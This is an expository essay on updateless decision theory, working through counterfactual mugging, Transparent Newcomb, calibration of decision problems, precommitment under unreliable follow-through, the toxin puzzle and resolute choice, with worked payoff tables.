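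### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai set out the theory, which was named later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), dated 13 August by *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, *S*, which can read its own source code. *S* receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and sensor readings, and must return an output *Y*. The world is a program that runs *S* as a part of it, although the agent may not know which of many possible programs the world is.

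The agent's output matters wherever the world program runs the agent's program *S* on the input *X*, or runs another program that always gives the same output as *S*, such as an accurate predictor's model of the agent. The agent chooses the output with the best average outcome across possible worlds, weighted by their prior probabilities. It never sets a world's probability to zero because of what it has observed, but it can ignore any world in which nothing depends on its response to *X*.

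McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out as a formula. For UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, it is

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E),\qquad f^*=\arg\max_f EU(f)$$

Here *f* is a policy, *E* is one way all the possible world programs might run, and *U* is the utility of *E*. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would occur if the agent's policy were *f*. When the input *X* arrives, the agent returns *f*\*(*X*). UDT 1.0 does the same sum for each possible output, but only for the one input it has received. In both versions, the agent uses *X* only to look up or work out its response, not as evidence about which world it is in.

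The function *M*, which Dai calls a mathematical intuition, has to estimate what would follow from each policy, although the agent's code produces only one of them. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals again. Dai left it open, along with the question of how to turn a preference about the physical world into a preference about programs.

### Learning, and functional decision theory

An updateless policy can prescribe different actions after different observations, although the name suggests an agent that does not learn. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent draws the balls one by one and states a probability of red before each draw. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears.

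The policy with the best average score is to always state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. That fraction starts at 5/10, falls to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, then rises to 3/7 if the next ball is white. An agent that updates its beliefs would give the same numbers, but a UDT agent chose them all before the first draw.

UDT is also easy to confuse with functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed as a rival to both CDT and EDT. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised it two years later. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents the three theories as versions of one calculation, which we can write as

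$$\sum_{S}P(S\text{ if }A)\,U(A,S)$$

where *A* is an act and *S* now stands for a state of the world. The theories differ over the "if". EDT reads it as conditional probability and CDT as causal influence, while FDT also allows for whatever depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, such as a twin's choice.

FDT is therefore mainly a view about what depends on a choice, while updatelessness is a view about which beliefs to use when choosing. Dai's theory includes both, but an agent could accept only the first. It would treat its twin's output as its own while still judging everything by its current beliefs. Such an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem but refuse to pay in the next example.

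### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard test case a few months before Dai's post, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, who is honest and predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after tails, and gives it $10,000 if so. The agent first hears of the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. The agent will never meet Omega again, and its choice affects nothing else.

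| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Value before the toss | Value once the agent knows it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

CDT and EDT use the agent's current beliefs, which now give heads a probability of zero, so they refuse to pay. UDT pays because it still gives heads its prior probability of one half. If Omega's predictions are right with probability *p*, paying is worth 5,000*p* − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *p*), so UDT pays whenever *p* is above 50.5%.

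As *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, CDT and EDT agents would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. Since they can foresee that they will later refuse, they have an incentive to modify themselves first, which is risky. One commenter on Nesov's essay asks you to imagine Omega saying that the coin landed heads, but that you will get nothing because you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays.

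The main objection is that the coin didn't land heads, so the agent gives away $100 for nothing. Paying Omega violates a principle that MacAskill (2019) defends in *A critique of functional decision theory*. Under this principle, called Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain what each option will yield should take the one that yields most.

Another commenter compared the case to a lottery with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, a neighbour buys one for you for $100, and it loses. It seems right to repay the neighbour. But we have lasting relationships with our neighbours and may want such favours again. Neither reason applies to Omega, so the comparison makes paying feel less strange without giving a reason to pay.

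Ordinary precommitment would avoid the conflict. Nobody disputes that an agent that knew about the game in advance would be wise to sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay. It would then pay to avoid the penalty. Nesov's agent learns of the game too late to sign anything, but UDT still recommends paying, as though the agent had made the commitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes recasting this style of decision theory in terms of commitment to resolve the impasse with its critics. The critics can still ask why an agent should honour a commitment it never made.

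Nesov's readers also invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and will otherwise play Omega's game. Paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) on average and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so UDT pays only if *p* is below about 33%. No-mega is not a counterexample to UDT, which still picks the best policy by its prior. But an agent facing Omega has to remember how likely it once thought it was to meet No-mega.

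### Transparent Newcomb

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The small box holds $1,000, and the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing.

The rules have to specify whether Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full or on seeing it empty. Otherwise, an agent that wanted to spite Omega could take both boxes if the large one was full, and only the large one if it was empty. If Omega filled the large box only when it predicted that the agent would leave the small one, any prediction would then be wrong.

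*Coherent Care*, an essay by Abram Demski, uses the rule that Omega imagines the agent seeing a full box, and fills the box if the agent would then leave the small one. In other versions Omega imagines the agent seeing an empty box, or considers both situations. If it considers both, it may insist that the agent leave the small box each time, or it may average the two, so that an agent that leaves the small box in only one situation has an even chance of finding the million. The winnings with a perfect Omega are as follows:

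| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Omega imagines it full | Omega imagines it empty | Omega insists on both | Omega averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
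| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

CDT and EDT agents follow the last policy, because once they can see the contents, taking the small box always adds $1,000. They get $1,000 under every rule. UDT's recommendation depends on the rule. If Omega imagines only an empty box, the best policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full.

This detail caused some confusion about *Coherent Care*, where part of the discussion has the agent leaving the small box even when the large one is empty. A reader correctly objected that under the essay's own rule, an agent that sees an empty box should take both. With a perfect Omega, the first two policies in the table do equally well, because neither agent ever sees an empty box. If Omega is right only 99% of the time, the first policy earns $990,000 on average, the second $990,010, and always taking both $11,000.

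Philosophers who favour taking both boxes are not persuaded by these totals. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who does so leaves with only $1,000. But many people who take one box in the ordinary problem want to keep their answer when the boxes are transparent. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. Instead, they argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there, and many of them agreed that this applies equally to transparent boxes.

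### One question or two

Perhaps both sides are right. An agent that sees a full box does best by taking both boxes, even though the best policy for such situations is to leave the small one. On this reading, EDT and UDT don't contradict each other, because EDT ranks acts given the agent's current beliefs and UDT ranks policies given the agent's prior.

*Coherent Care* finds this view in several places. MacAskill suggests that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversation, and sees it in Cole Wyeth's distinction between action theories and policy theories.

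Others make the same distinction but think decision theory covers only one side of it. According to a passage in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, decision theories tell us which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One reply there is that this is an attempt to win by definition.

Separating the question of which act is best from the question of which policy is best does not settle which theory an agent should act on. An agent in front of a full box must still either take the small one or leave it. If it should always follow the theory of acts, then it will abandon the best policy whenever the two theories disagree.

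### Decision problems as tests of a procedure

Demski's case against the two-question reading starts with the definition of a decision problem. Decision theorists usually describe an agent's beliefs and available actions, then ask what it should do. Demski calls this a decision-point and thinks it suits someone giving advice. A designer instead has to choose a decision procedure, a rule that gives an action for every decision-point. For a designer, a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness.

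Transparent Newcomb fits this definition well. The function first runs the procedure on the decision-point in which the large box is full, and fills the box or leaves it empty depending on the output. It then runs the procedure on what the agent actually sees, and pays out. The function may call the procedure any number of times but can't access the procedure's source code, which excludes environments such as the Omega that reads the first lines of a program.

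The definition matters because some procedures don't fit some problems. The standard example is the Smoking Lesion, an imaginary world where a genetic lesion causes cancer and also tends to make people smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. An agent would enjoy smoking whether or not it gets cancer. CDT recommends smoking, since it does no harm. EDT is usually said to recommend against it, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

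Suppose half the population has the lesion, including 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. If everyone in this population is a CDT agent who enjoys smoking, they all smoke, so only half of smokers have the lesion, not 90%. A CDT agent that knows how it decides must either disbelieve the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to it. The problem looks sound as a decision-point because the beliefs it describes obey the laws of probability. The fault appears only when we specify the agents' decision procedure and compare their beliefs with the world that results.

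EDT may not fit the problem either. According to the "tickle defence", an agent that notices its own urge to smoke already has the bad news, so smoking tells it nothing more and it can smoke, as CDT recommends. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defends a modest form of this argument, in which the right process of deliberation breaks the correlation between the agent's act and the state of the world.

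The philosopher David Lewis accepted that such problems can't arise for a fully rational agent that knows itself, but thought a decision theory should also advise agents that are only partly rational. Demski replies that this makes sense for advising agents but not for designing them, because designers don't build in flaws on purpose. The reply is weaker for embedded agents, which often know themselves poorly whatever their designers intended. Demski concedes that perfect calibration is unrealistic and would eventually replace it with guarantees about what an agent can learn, including about its own behaviour.

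### Two standards of calibration

*Coherent Care* calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if it gives the agent accurate beliefs, and offers two ways to make this exact. Under observation calibration, the problem gives the agent an observation *o* each time it consults the procedure, and the agent has no other memory. Its beliefs must then match the true probabilities:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(w)=P(w\mid o)\quad\text{whenever } P(o)>0$$

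Here *P*(*w* | *o*) is the probability of the world *w* given *o* when this procedure is in the problem. The requirement doesn't apply to observations that never really occur.

The Smoking Lesion fails this test for CDT, because the agent believes that 90% of smokers have the lesion but the true figure is 50%. Transparent Newcomb passes for every procedure. An agent that would take both boxes sees an empty box and believes it is empty. It sees a full box only in Omega's imagination, and the test ignores imagined observations. Counterfactual mugging also passes, since the agent hears "tails" only when the coin landed tails.

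Subjective-state calibration is stricter because it also covers the cases that Omega imagines. Whenever the problem gives the agent a certain set of beliefs, those beliefs have to be accurate across all such cases, real or imaginary. The usual version of Transparent Newcomb fails this test because Omega imagines an agent who believes the box is full, when the real box may be empty. We can repair the problem by letting the agent believe only that the box appears full. The agent then has to consider whether it is imaginary.

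This can give even CDT a reason to leave the small box behind, by the same argument as when Omega simulates the agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The stricter standard therefore gives updateful theories the information they need to do well. One drawback, in Demski's view, is that the standard requires a rule for counting real and imaginary cases, and such rules are controversial. It also makes idle thoughts matter, because even if Omega imagines the agent in some situation and does nothing with the result, the agent has to allow for the chance that it is in that thought.

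Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. Almost any problem that meets the stricter standard can be redescribed as one that meets the looser standard, but the reverse seems to require limits on what a predictor may imagine. Demski accepts that the two may be equally general.

The argument against the two-question reading then runs as follows:

1. A decision problem is a function of a whole decision procedure, since otherwise we can't tell whether an agent could face it.
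2. We should test procedures only on problems that are calibrated for them.
3. Observation calibration is the better standard, because it is more general.
4. The better of two procedures is the one with the higher average utility on such a problem.
5. Leaving the small box and paying Omega have the higher average utility, so they are simply the better decisions.

The first two steps are persuasive, and the Smoking Lesion illustrates them well, but the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Someone who thinks there are two questions could use calibration to discard defective problems and still judge each act by what the agent believes when it acts. Demski leaves readers free to accept or reject this step, so the argument from design doesn't by itself refute the other view. It shows that anyone who judges designs by their average results has no separate question left for EDT to answer.

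Observation calibration also brings back EDT's difficulty with actions of probability zero, since an agent with accurate beliefs about itself is certain which actions it won't take. Demski suggests giving each action a tiny chance of happening by accident, or requiring accurate beliefs only about things other than the agent's actions.

One reader had the opposite intuition about the two examples. In the Smoking Lesion the correlation is imperfect, so an agent with the lesion could still resist the urge to smoke. But if Omega is perfect and the large box is full, the agent can't take both boxes without contradicting the description of the problem, so taking both shouldn't count as an option.

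Demski's definition answers this, because the function returns a definite result for a procedure that would take both boxes, which is that the agent finds the large box empty. An action can also be valuable because it would contradict the situation the agent faces. Suppose Omega serves only meals that it predicts the agent will eat. An agent served a meal it dislikes could reason that it is bound to eat it, but an agent that would refuse such a meal is never served one. Demski therefore usually counts it in a procedure's favour if a bad situation can't arise for it, though not always, since a procedure could avoid good situations in the same way.

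### Decisions that work against each other

Demski's other argument starts from agents in nature, which are collections of parts and behaviours that serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's parts don't usually work against each other. Demski concludes that good advice shouldn't set one of an agent's decisions against another, and thinks even people who prefer the stricter standard of calibration should accept this.

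One way to make the principle exact is to look for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one decision-point better off, by its own beliefs and goals, and none worse off. If a procedure can be improved in this way, its decisions are in conflict.

In a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 after either result, while one that always refuses gets nothing. A CDT agent refuses each time, because paying now has no effect on what it would have done after the other result. An EDT agent may pay, because its decision after tails is good evidence of what it would have done after heads.

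In Nesov's original case, however, the principle doesn't require the agent to pay. The agent decides only after the coin lands tails, and by then it believes paying would leave it $100 worse off. We can fault it for refusing only if we assume it still cares about what would have happened after heads.

Demski accepts this, and sketches a theory in which it depends on the agent's values. The agent is uncertain about some facts that bear on what it ought to care about. If the result of the coin toss is one of them, the agent may care only about the world in which the coin landed as it did, and it can reasonably refuse to pay. The agent should be completely updateful if every fact is of this kind, and should follow ordinary UDT if none is. Demski isn't sure of the details, but on this view refusing to pay need not be a mistake, which is a considerable concession to the critics.

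### The prior that UDT needs

The argument from design also has a limitation. UDT defines the best procedure for each problem that meets observation calibration, but not one procedure that is best for all of them. To find the best policy, the agent needs a prior, but Demski acknowledges that the problem gives it only its current beliefs.

In counterfactual mugging, those beliefs give heads a probability of zero, so the probability of heads before the toss can't be recovered from them. UDT pays if that prior probability was above about 1% and refuses if it was lower. The difficulty is greater if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because UDT's answer then depends on whether the prior already includes that digit. Demski regards deciding which mathematical truths a prior should contain as one of the main unsolved problems for supporters of UDT.

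CDT and EDT can recommend an action using only the agent's current beliefs, though for CDT these must include beliefs about what causes what. They may be the best choice for fewer problems, but they require less information.

An updateless strategy requires little extra from an agent like AIXI, which already has a prior. It is harder for an agent whose concepts change as it learns, because its old prior may have assigned no probabilities to the possibilities it now considers. Demski suggests that such an agent could keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise that prior when it gains new concepts.

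## Updateless strategies when the agent may fail to carry them out

Updateless decision theory ranks policies by what would happen if the agent followed them. An agent that adopts a policy today relies on its later selves to carry it out, and a fault, outside interference or temptation may stop them. The highest-ranked policy can therefore be a bad one to attempt.

### Following a policy and trying to follow it

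Let *V*(π) be the expected utility of following the policy π, judged by the agent's prior. Let *T*(π) be the policy the agent would really end up following if it tried to follow π. UDT in its usual form chooses the policy with the highest *V*(π). An agent that may fail should choose

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}V(T(\pi))$$

The two rules agree if the agent always does as it plans. *T* covers hardware faults, such as those that make a robot smash a pump after it selected "clean", and cases in which the hardware works but the agent changes its mind. An agent can make the correction and still choose by its prior, as long as the prior includes beliefs about how well the agent keeps to its plans.

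*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) illustrates the difference with an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10, an evening of drinking −50, and staying at home 0. "Go and don't drink" is the best policy. But if she gives herself a 70% chance of drinking, trying to follow it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 50 = −32, so she should stay at home. The choice has the same structure as Sink or Swim, with temptation in place of a fault.

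Under Meacham's own cohesive decision theory, which closely resembles UDT, an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and utilities. The theory ranks complete strategies on the assumption that the agent follows them, so it implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar. Meacham acknowledges this as one of the theory's counterintuitive results.

### A coin that rewards refusal

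Cole Wyeth describes a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the agent has to turn money down. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega offers the agent $10. If it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000, but only to an agent that would have refused the $10. Before the toss, the expected payoff is $500 for an agent certain to refuse and $5 for one certain to accept.

Wyeth doesn't say how Omega treats an agent that might either accept or refuse the $10. The following calculation, which is not Wyeth's, tries two possible rules. Let *q* be the probability that the agent refuses when Omega offers the money.

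Under the first rule, Omega pays in proportion to *q*, so after heads the agent receives $1,000*q* on average. The agent's expected winnings are

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1000q+\tfrac12\cdot 10(1-q)=5+495q$$

Under the second rule, Omega pays the full $1,000 after heads if *q* is at least 0.95, and otherwise pays nothing. The expected winnings are then

$$\begin{cases}5(1-q) & \text{if } q<0.95\\[2pt] 500+5(1-q) & \text{if } q\ge 0.95\end{cases}$$

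| Chance of refusing | Winnings if Omega pays in proportion | Winnings if Omega requires 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.6 | $302.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.9 | $450.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.95 | $475.25 | $500.25 |
| 0.99 | $495.05 | $500.05 |
| 1 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

If Omega pays in proportion to *q*, an unreliable agent should still try to refuse, because every increase in *q* raises the payment. If Omega requires a *q* of 0.95, an agent that can't get above 0.9 does best to take the $10. Refusing is still the better policy and would be worth $500 to an agent certain to follow it, but trying to refuse is worth only 50 cents to this agent.

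However, the agent should give up only if it is fairly sure of its weakness. Suppose it doesn't know whether its best efforts would give it a *q* of 0.9 or 0.95. Trying is worth more than $5 as long as the probability that *q* would be 0.95 is above about 0.9%, because success pays so much more than failure costs.

The same calculation shows how much better self-control is worth. Suppose an agent that tries to refuse has a *q* of 0.6, and a device could raise it to 0.99. If Omega requires a *q* of at least 0.95, the device raises the agent's expected winnings from $2 to $500.05, a gain of about $498. The gain is about $495 if the agent would otherwise have taken the $10. If Omega instead pays in proportion to *q*, the device is worth about $193.

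Repeated temptation makes the requirement harder to meet. Suppose Omega offers the $10 several times after tails, and after heads pays the $1,000 only to an agent with at least a 95% chance of refusing every offer. An agent that refuses each offer with an independent probability of 99% has a 95.1% chance of refusing five offers, so it qualifies. With six offers, the chance falls to 94.1% and the agent no longer qualifies.

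### Binding an action and showing that it is bound

The calculation assumes that Omega knows *q* exactly, but a real predictor has to estimate it from what it can see of the agent. A commitment must therefore be binding, so that the later action is certain or nearly certain, and legible, so that the predictor can recognise it. The wiki entry *Pre-Commitment* separates these requirements in its discussion of Newcomb's problem, where a commitment earns the million if Omega can read it and is binding if the agent follows through.

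In the coin case, only Omega's estimate determines whether it pays after heads, and only the true *q* determines how often the agent takes the $10 after tails. With the requirement of 0.95, the expected winnings are as follows:

| | Omega estimates 0.6 | Omega estimates 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance of refusing is 0.6 | $2.00 | $502.00 |
| The true chance of refusing is 0.99 | $0.05 | $500.05 |

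If a device binds the agent without Omega noticing, the agent gives up the $10 and gets nothing for it. A fake commitment that convinces Omega leaves the agent slightly better off than a real one. The program that opened with an honest-looking statement and then took both of Omega's boxes profited in the same way. An agent has a reason to bind itself only if the predictor is hard to fool, or if real commitments are easier to recognise than fake ones.

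*Pre-Commitment* also distinguishes formal from effective commitment. An agent commits itself formally when it does something that others can check, such as paying a deposit, making a public promise or rewriting its source code. Effective commitment requires no such step. In a deterministic universe, an agent's state and surroundings already settle what it will do, so a predictor that knew enough about them could predict the action. On this view, a formal commitment only makes the agent easier to predict. That is true of a promise the agent would have kept anyway, but a deposit can also change what the agent does. An agent that will lose a $20 deposit if it takes Omega's $10 has an ordinary reason to refuse.

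A deposit made after Omega has formed its estimate comes too late to change it, just as reprogramming oneself in front of the boxes does. Meacham adds that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the boxes before the agent is born, a CDT agent has no reason to take only one box, even if it can bind itself perfectly.

### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) examines whether an agent that can't bind itself is at fault, through an example in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She eats whichever pieces she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden.

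Meacham puts numbers on the story. The first piece is half the apple and worth ½, the next is worth ¼, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion costs 10. Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Eve reasons as follows:

1. One piece can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite number.
2. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking this one gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled.
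3. She should therefore take it.
4. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

This argument assumes that taking one piece neither influences her later choices nor provides evidence about them. If Eve thought that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, she should refuse it.

If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to taking only, say, the first million pieces. An ordinary plan to stop there wouldn't help, because when Satan offered the next piece she would have the same reason as before to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve does nothing irrational, because each of her choices is correct when she makes it and rationality imposes no further standard on the whole series. She suffers because she lacks the ability to bind herself, as someone might suffer from lacking strength or money.

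Meacham rejects this defence of ordinary decision theory. If a theory leads agents to disaster in one situation, the fact that they would have been fine in another situation with more options doesn't excuse it. We could excuse the theory if every rule led agents who can't bind themselves to the same disaster, but cohesive decision theory doesn't. It permits Eve to stop after some number of pieces, because she would have bound herself to a strategy of that kind, and Meacham says that following it takes no more willpower than following CDT or EDT.

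Meacham's objection works against a claim about which rule is correct, but it is less useful to an agent that already tends to keep eating. A rule that prescribes stopping doesn't help Eve unless she stops, and the alcoholic's case shows what can happen when an agent relies on a prescription it is unlikely to follow. An embedded agent needs to know both which strategy would be best and how likely it is to follow that strategy.

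#### How reliable a binding has to be

Suppose that in Satan's apple, Eve decides to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one by accident. Because there are infinitely many pieces, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues, who credit this observation to Jamie Dreier, conclude that binding helps Eve only if it rules out such accidents completely. In the coin case, by contrast, a 95% chance of refusing is enough under one rule, and any increase in that chance helps under the other.

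They also describe a weaker ability to form an intention that makes a later action more likely. In their example, Fred says "0" or "1" on an infinite series of occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single choice affects whether he wins, so he has no reason to prefer either number on any occasion. If forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to say "1" infinitely often, he is irrational not to form it. If he forms it and still says "0" every time, he has just been unlucky. An embedded agent is more likely to have this ability than the power to bind itself absolutely, and the device in the coin case improves this ability.

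#### Extra options or extra willpower

Meacham points out that an ability to bind oneself could be either an extra option, such as pressing a button that leads straight to the outcome of a whole plan, or willpower, which lets an agent make a plan and then invariably carry it out. Arntzenius and colleagues need the extra option for their argument. Willpower wouldn't help an agent that always follows ordinary decision theory, because the theory would tell it to take the piece when Satan offered one too many, and an agent that refused would no longer be following the theory.

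An agent that rewrites its program to refuse the $10 has pressed such a button, but one that plans to refuse without rewriting its program has to rely on something like willpower. The next question is whether having good reasons to refuse can give the agent that willpower.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, you will receive the money tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you may change your mind as soon as you have been paid.

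Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that you can't win, which runs roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, whatever you then do.
2. You will therefore have no good reason to drink the toxin, and a strong reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a strong reason not to.
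5. So you can't form the intention, and you won't get the money.

Like Omega, the scanner reads you before you act, but the payment depends on your intention rather than your action. You would do best if the scanner detected the intention at midnight and you were no longer bound by it in the afternoon. But a clear-sighted person may not be able to really intend something unless they expect to do it.

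The puzzle is whether you can form the intention to drink the toxin by reasoning alone, with no mechanism to make you drink it. A side bet would remove the puzzle by giving you a reason to drink, and so would an operation that made you drink regardless of what you thought at the time. An agent that can edit its program could install a routine for drinking the toxin and let the scanner detect it.

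#### Gauthier's answer

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent can intend to drink the toxin, because drinking it is rational. He judges an action by the course of action it belongs to. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you with $1 million and a day of illness, which is much better than never forming the intention, so he considers the whole course rational, including the drinking.

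Gauthier argues that nobody can plan to form the intention, collect the money and then change their mind, even if this third course would be better than the other two. If you expect to change your mind, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will find no intention.

Levy accepts that forming the intention is rational but denies that this makes the drinking rational. Gauthier judges courses of action by comparing their results with those of the alternatives. By the same standard, we should compare drinking with not drinking, and not drinking has the better result. A rational course of action can therefore contain an irrational step. Gauthier also holds that people who stick to good plans do better overall than people who reconsider at every step. Levy replies that this could be true even if some steps were irrational.

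Levy has the stronger argument if the question is which action is best in the afternoon. But anyone who accepts the objection can't expect to drink, so they may be unable to form the intention to drink and may lose the million. Levy allows that Kavka may have been right about this.

#### Where Gauthier and UDT part company

Gauthier allows an agent to abandon a plan if carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than if it had never made the plan. The plan to drink the toxin passes this test, because someone who drinks it is still much richer than someone who never formed the intention.

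Gauthier's test gives a different result for Omega's coin. After tails, an agent that keeps to its plan to refuse the $10 gets nothing, while one that had never made the plan would have the money, so the test permits the agent to take it. Under UDT, the agent should refuse, because the plan was a good one before the toss. Gauthier's argument therefore supports keeping commitments that have left the agent better off, but not those that turned out badly by chance. An agent that used his test would take the $10 whenever the coin landed tails, so Omega would pay it nothing after heads.

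### Resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general difficulty: a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice in it seems well suited to their concerns. Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) takes up a distinction that the economist Robert Strotz had made between two ways of responding to this difficulty, and McClennen defends a third. The alcoholic's evening illustrates all three:

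- A **myopic** chooser goes to the bar for the atmosphere, without considering what she will want once she is there, and drinks.
- A **sophisticated** chooser predicts that she would drink and stays at home.
- A **resolute** chooser plans to go and not drink, and then keeps to the plan because it was her plan.

Sophisticated choice resembles one-step planning, while resolute choice is closer to UDT. A resolute chooser usually keeps a resolution she made, whereas under UDT an agent should also act on a plan it never considered. But we could extend resolute choice to include resolutions that someone would have made if they had thought about the matter earlier, which would make it very close to UDT.

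If it works, resolute choice gives the best result of the three. McClennen argued that it is rational, but a particular agent may still be unable to do it. His readers also disagree about what resoluteness is. Sometimes it seems to be an ability to make internal commitments, and sometimes a willingness to take earlier plans into account when deciding what to do now, which an agent could have without being able to commit.

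#### Reasons and mechanisms

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that someone who acts on an earlier decision is in rational control at the time, and that the decision has authority over what they do. On this view, the decision does not set off a mechanism that later takes over the agent and forces it to act. In the coin case, such an agent would refuse the $10 because it had decided to, while remaining free to accept.

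For an embedded agent, this contrast is less sharp than it looks. An earlier decision has authority over a robot only because something in the robot's program retrieves it and gives it weight. That is also a mechanism, though it works through the robot's reasoning instead of bypassing it. The two ways of binding fail under different conditions. A clever argument might persuade a robot to abandon a decision it keeps only because it sees a reason to, but the argument would not open a time lock on the robot's arm. If the lock broke, a robot that still respected its decision would be unaffected.

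Much of the philosophical debate is about whether an agent would be justified in keeping its plan, but Omega's payment depends on whether the agent will keep it. Arguments about justification affect the calculation only to the extent that they change what the agent does. An agent fully convinced by McClennen can still have a *q* of 0.6, while one that thinks resolute choice is nonsense can have a *q* of 0.99 because it has paid a deposit.

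### Commitments that an agent can run

The researcher Martín Soto describes many positions between updateless and not updateless, though discussions of UDT often treat these as the only two options. In Soto's account, an agent updates on a piece of information if its decisions would have been different had that information been different. An updateless commitment is a decision not to update on certain information.

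Suppose an agent facing Omega's coin might learn how the coin landed, whether Omega keeps its promises, and whether the agent urgently needs $10 for medicine. It could commit to ignoring any combination of these three facts, which gives eight possible commitments. They range from ignoring nothing, which makes the agent completely updateful, to ignoring all three, which makes it completely updateless. Ignoring only the coin's result is probably the most sensible. An agent that also ignored evidence about Omega's honesty would turn down the $10 even after learning that Omega never pays anyone.

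An agent becomes more updateless when it adds to what it already ignores. But we can't always rank two agents this way. If one ignores only the coin and the other ignores only Omega's honesty, each ignores something the other uses.

One reader asked whether a completely updateless agent would have to take the same action forever, since nothing it learned could change its decisions. That seems to follow if "decision" means an action, so the account fits UDT better if "decision" means the choice of a policy.

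#### Why only some commitments exist

A real agent can't commit to ignoring just any set of things. Soto treats a commitment as a program that the agent can run, rewrite itself into, or wrap around its existing program as a filter. If the agent could learn infinitely many things, there would be uncountably many sets of things to ignore but only countably many programs. Most of these sets would therefore have no program that picks them out, and no agent could commit to ignoring exactly the things in them.

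The commitments that do exist include short rules such as "ignore these five facts" and "use only these five facts". For anything more complicated, the agent needs a program that inspects each piece of information and decides whether to let it through. This creates further difficulties:

- **The agent doesn't know everything it might learn.** There are statements that it has never considered, so it has to choose a filter by the filter's general properties, without knowing how it will treat every case. Soto regards this as a normal part of choosing how to think, but advises against committing while too ignorant.
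- **Examining a filter can reveal what the agent wanted to ignore.** To find out how a filter would treat a statement, the agent may have to think about that statement, and it may then have learned too much.
- **Simple filters are crude, and clever ones are hard to predict.** A filter could reject every message containing a certain word. It could also run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each message, but then the copy would be exposed to the information.

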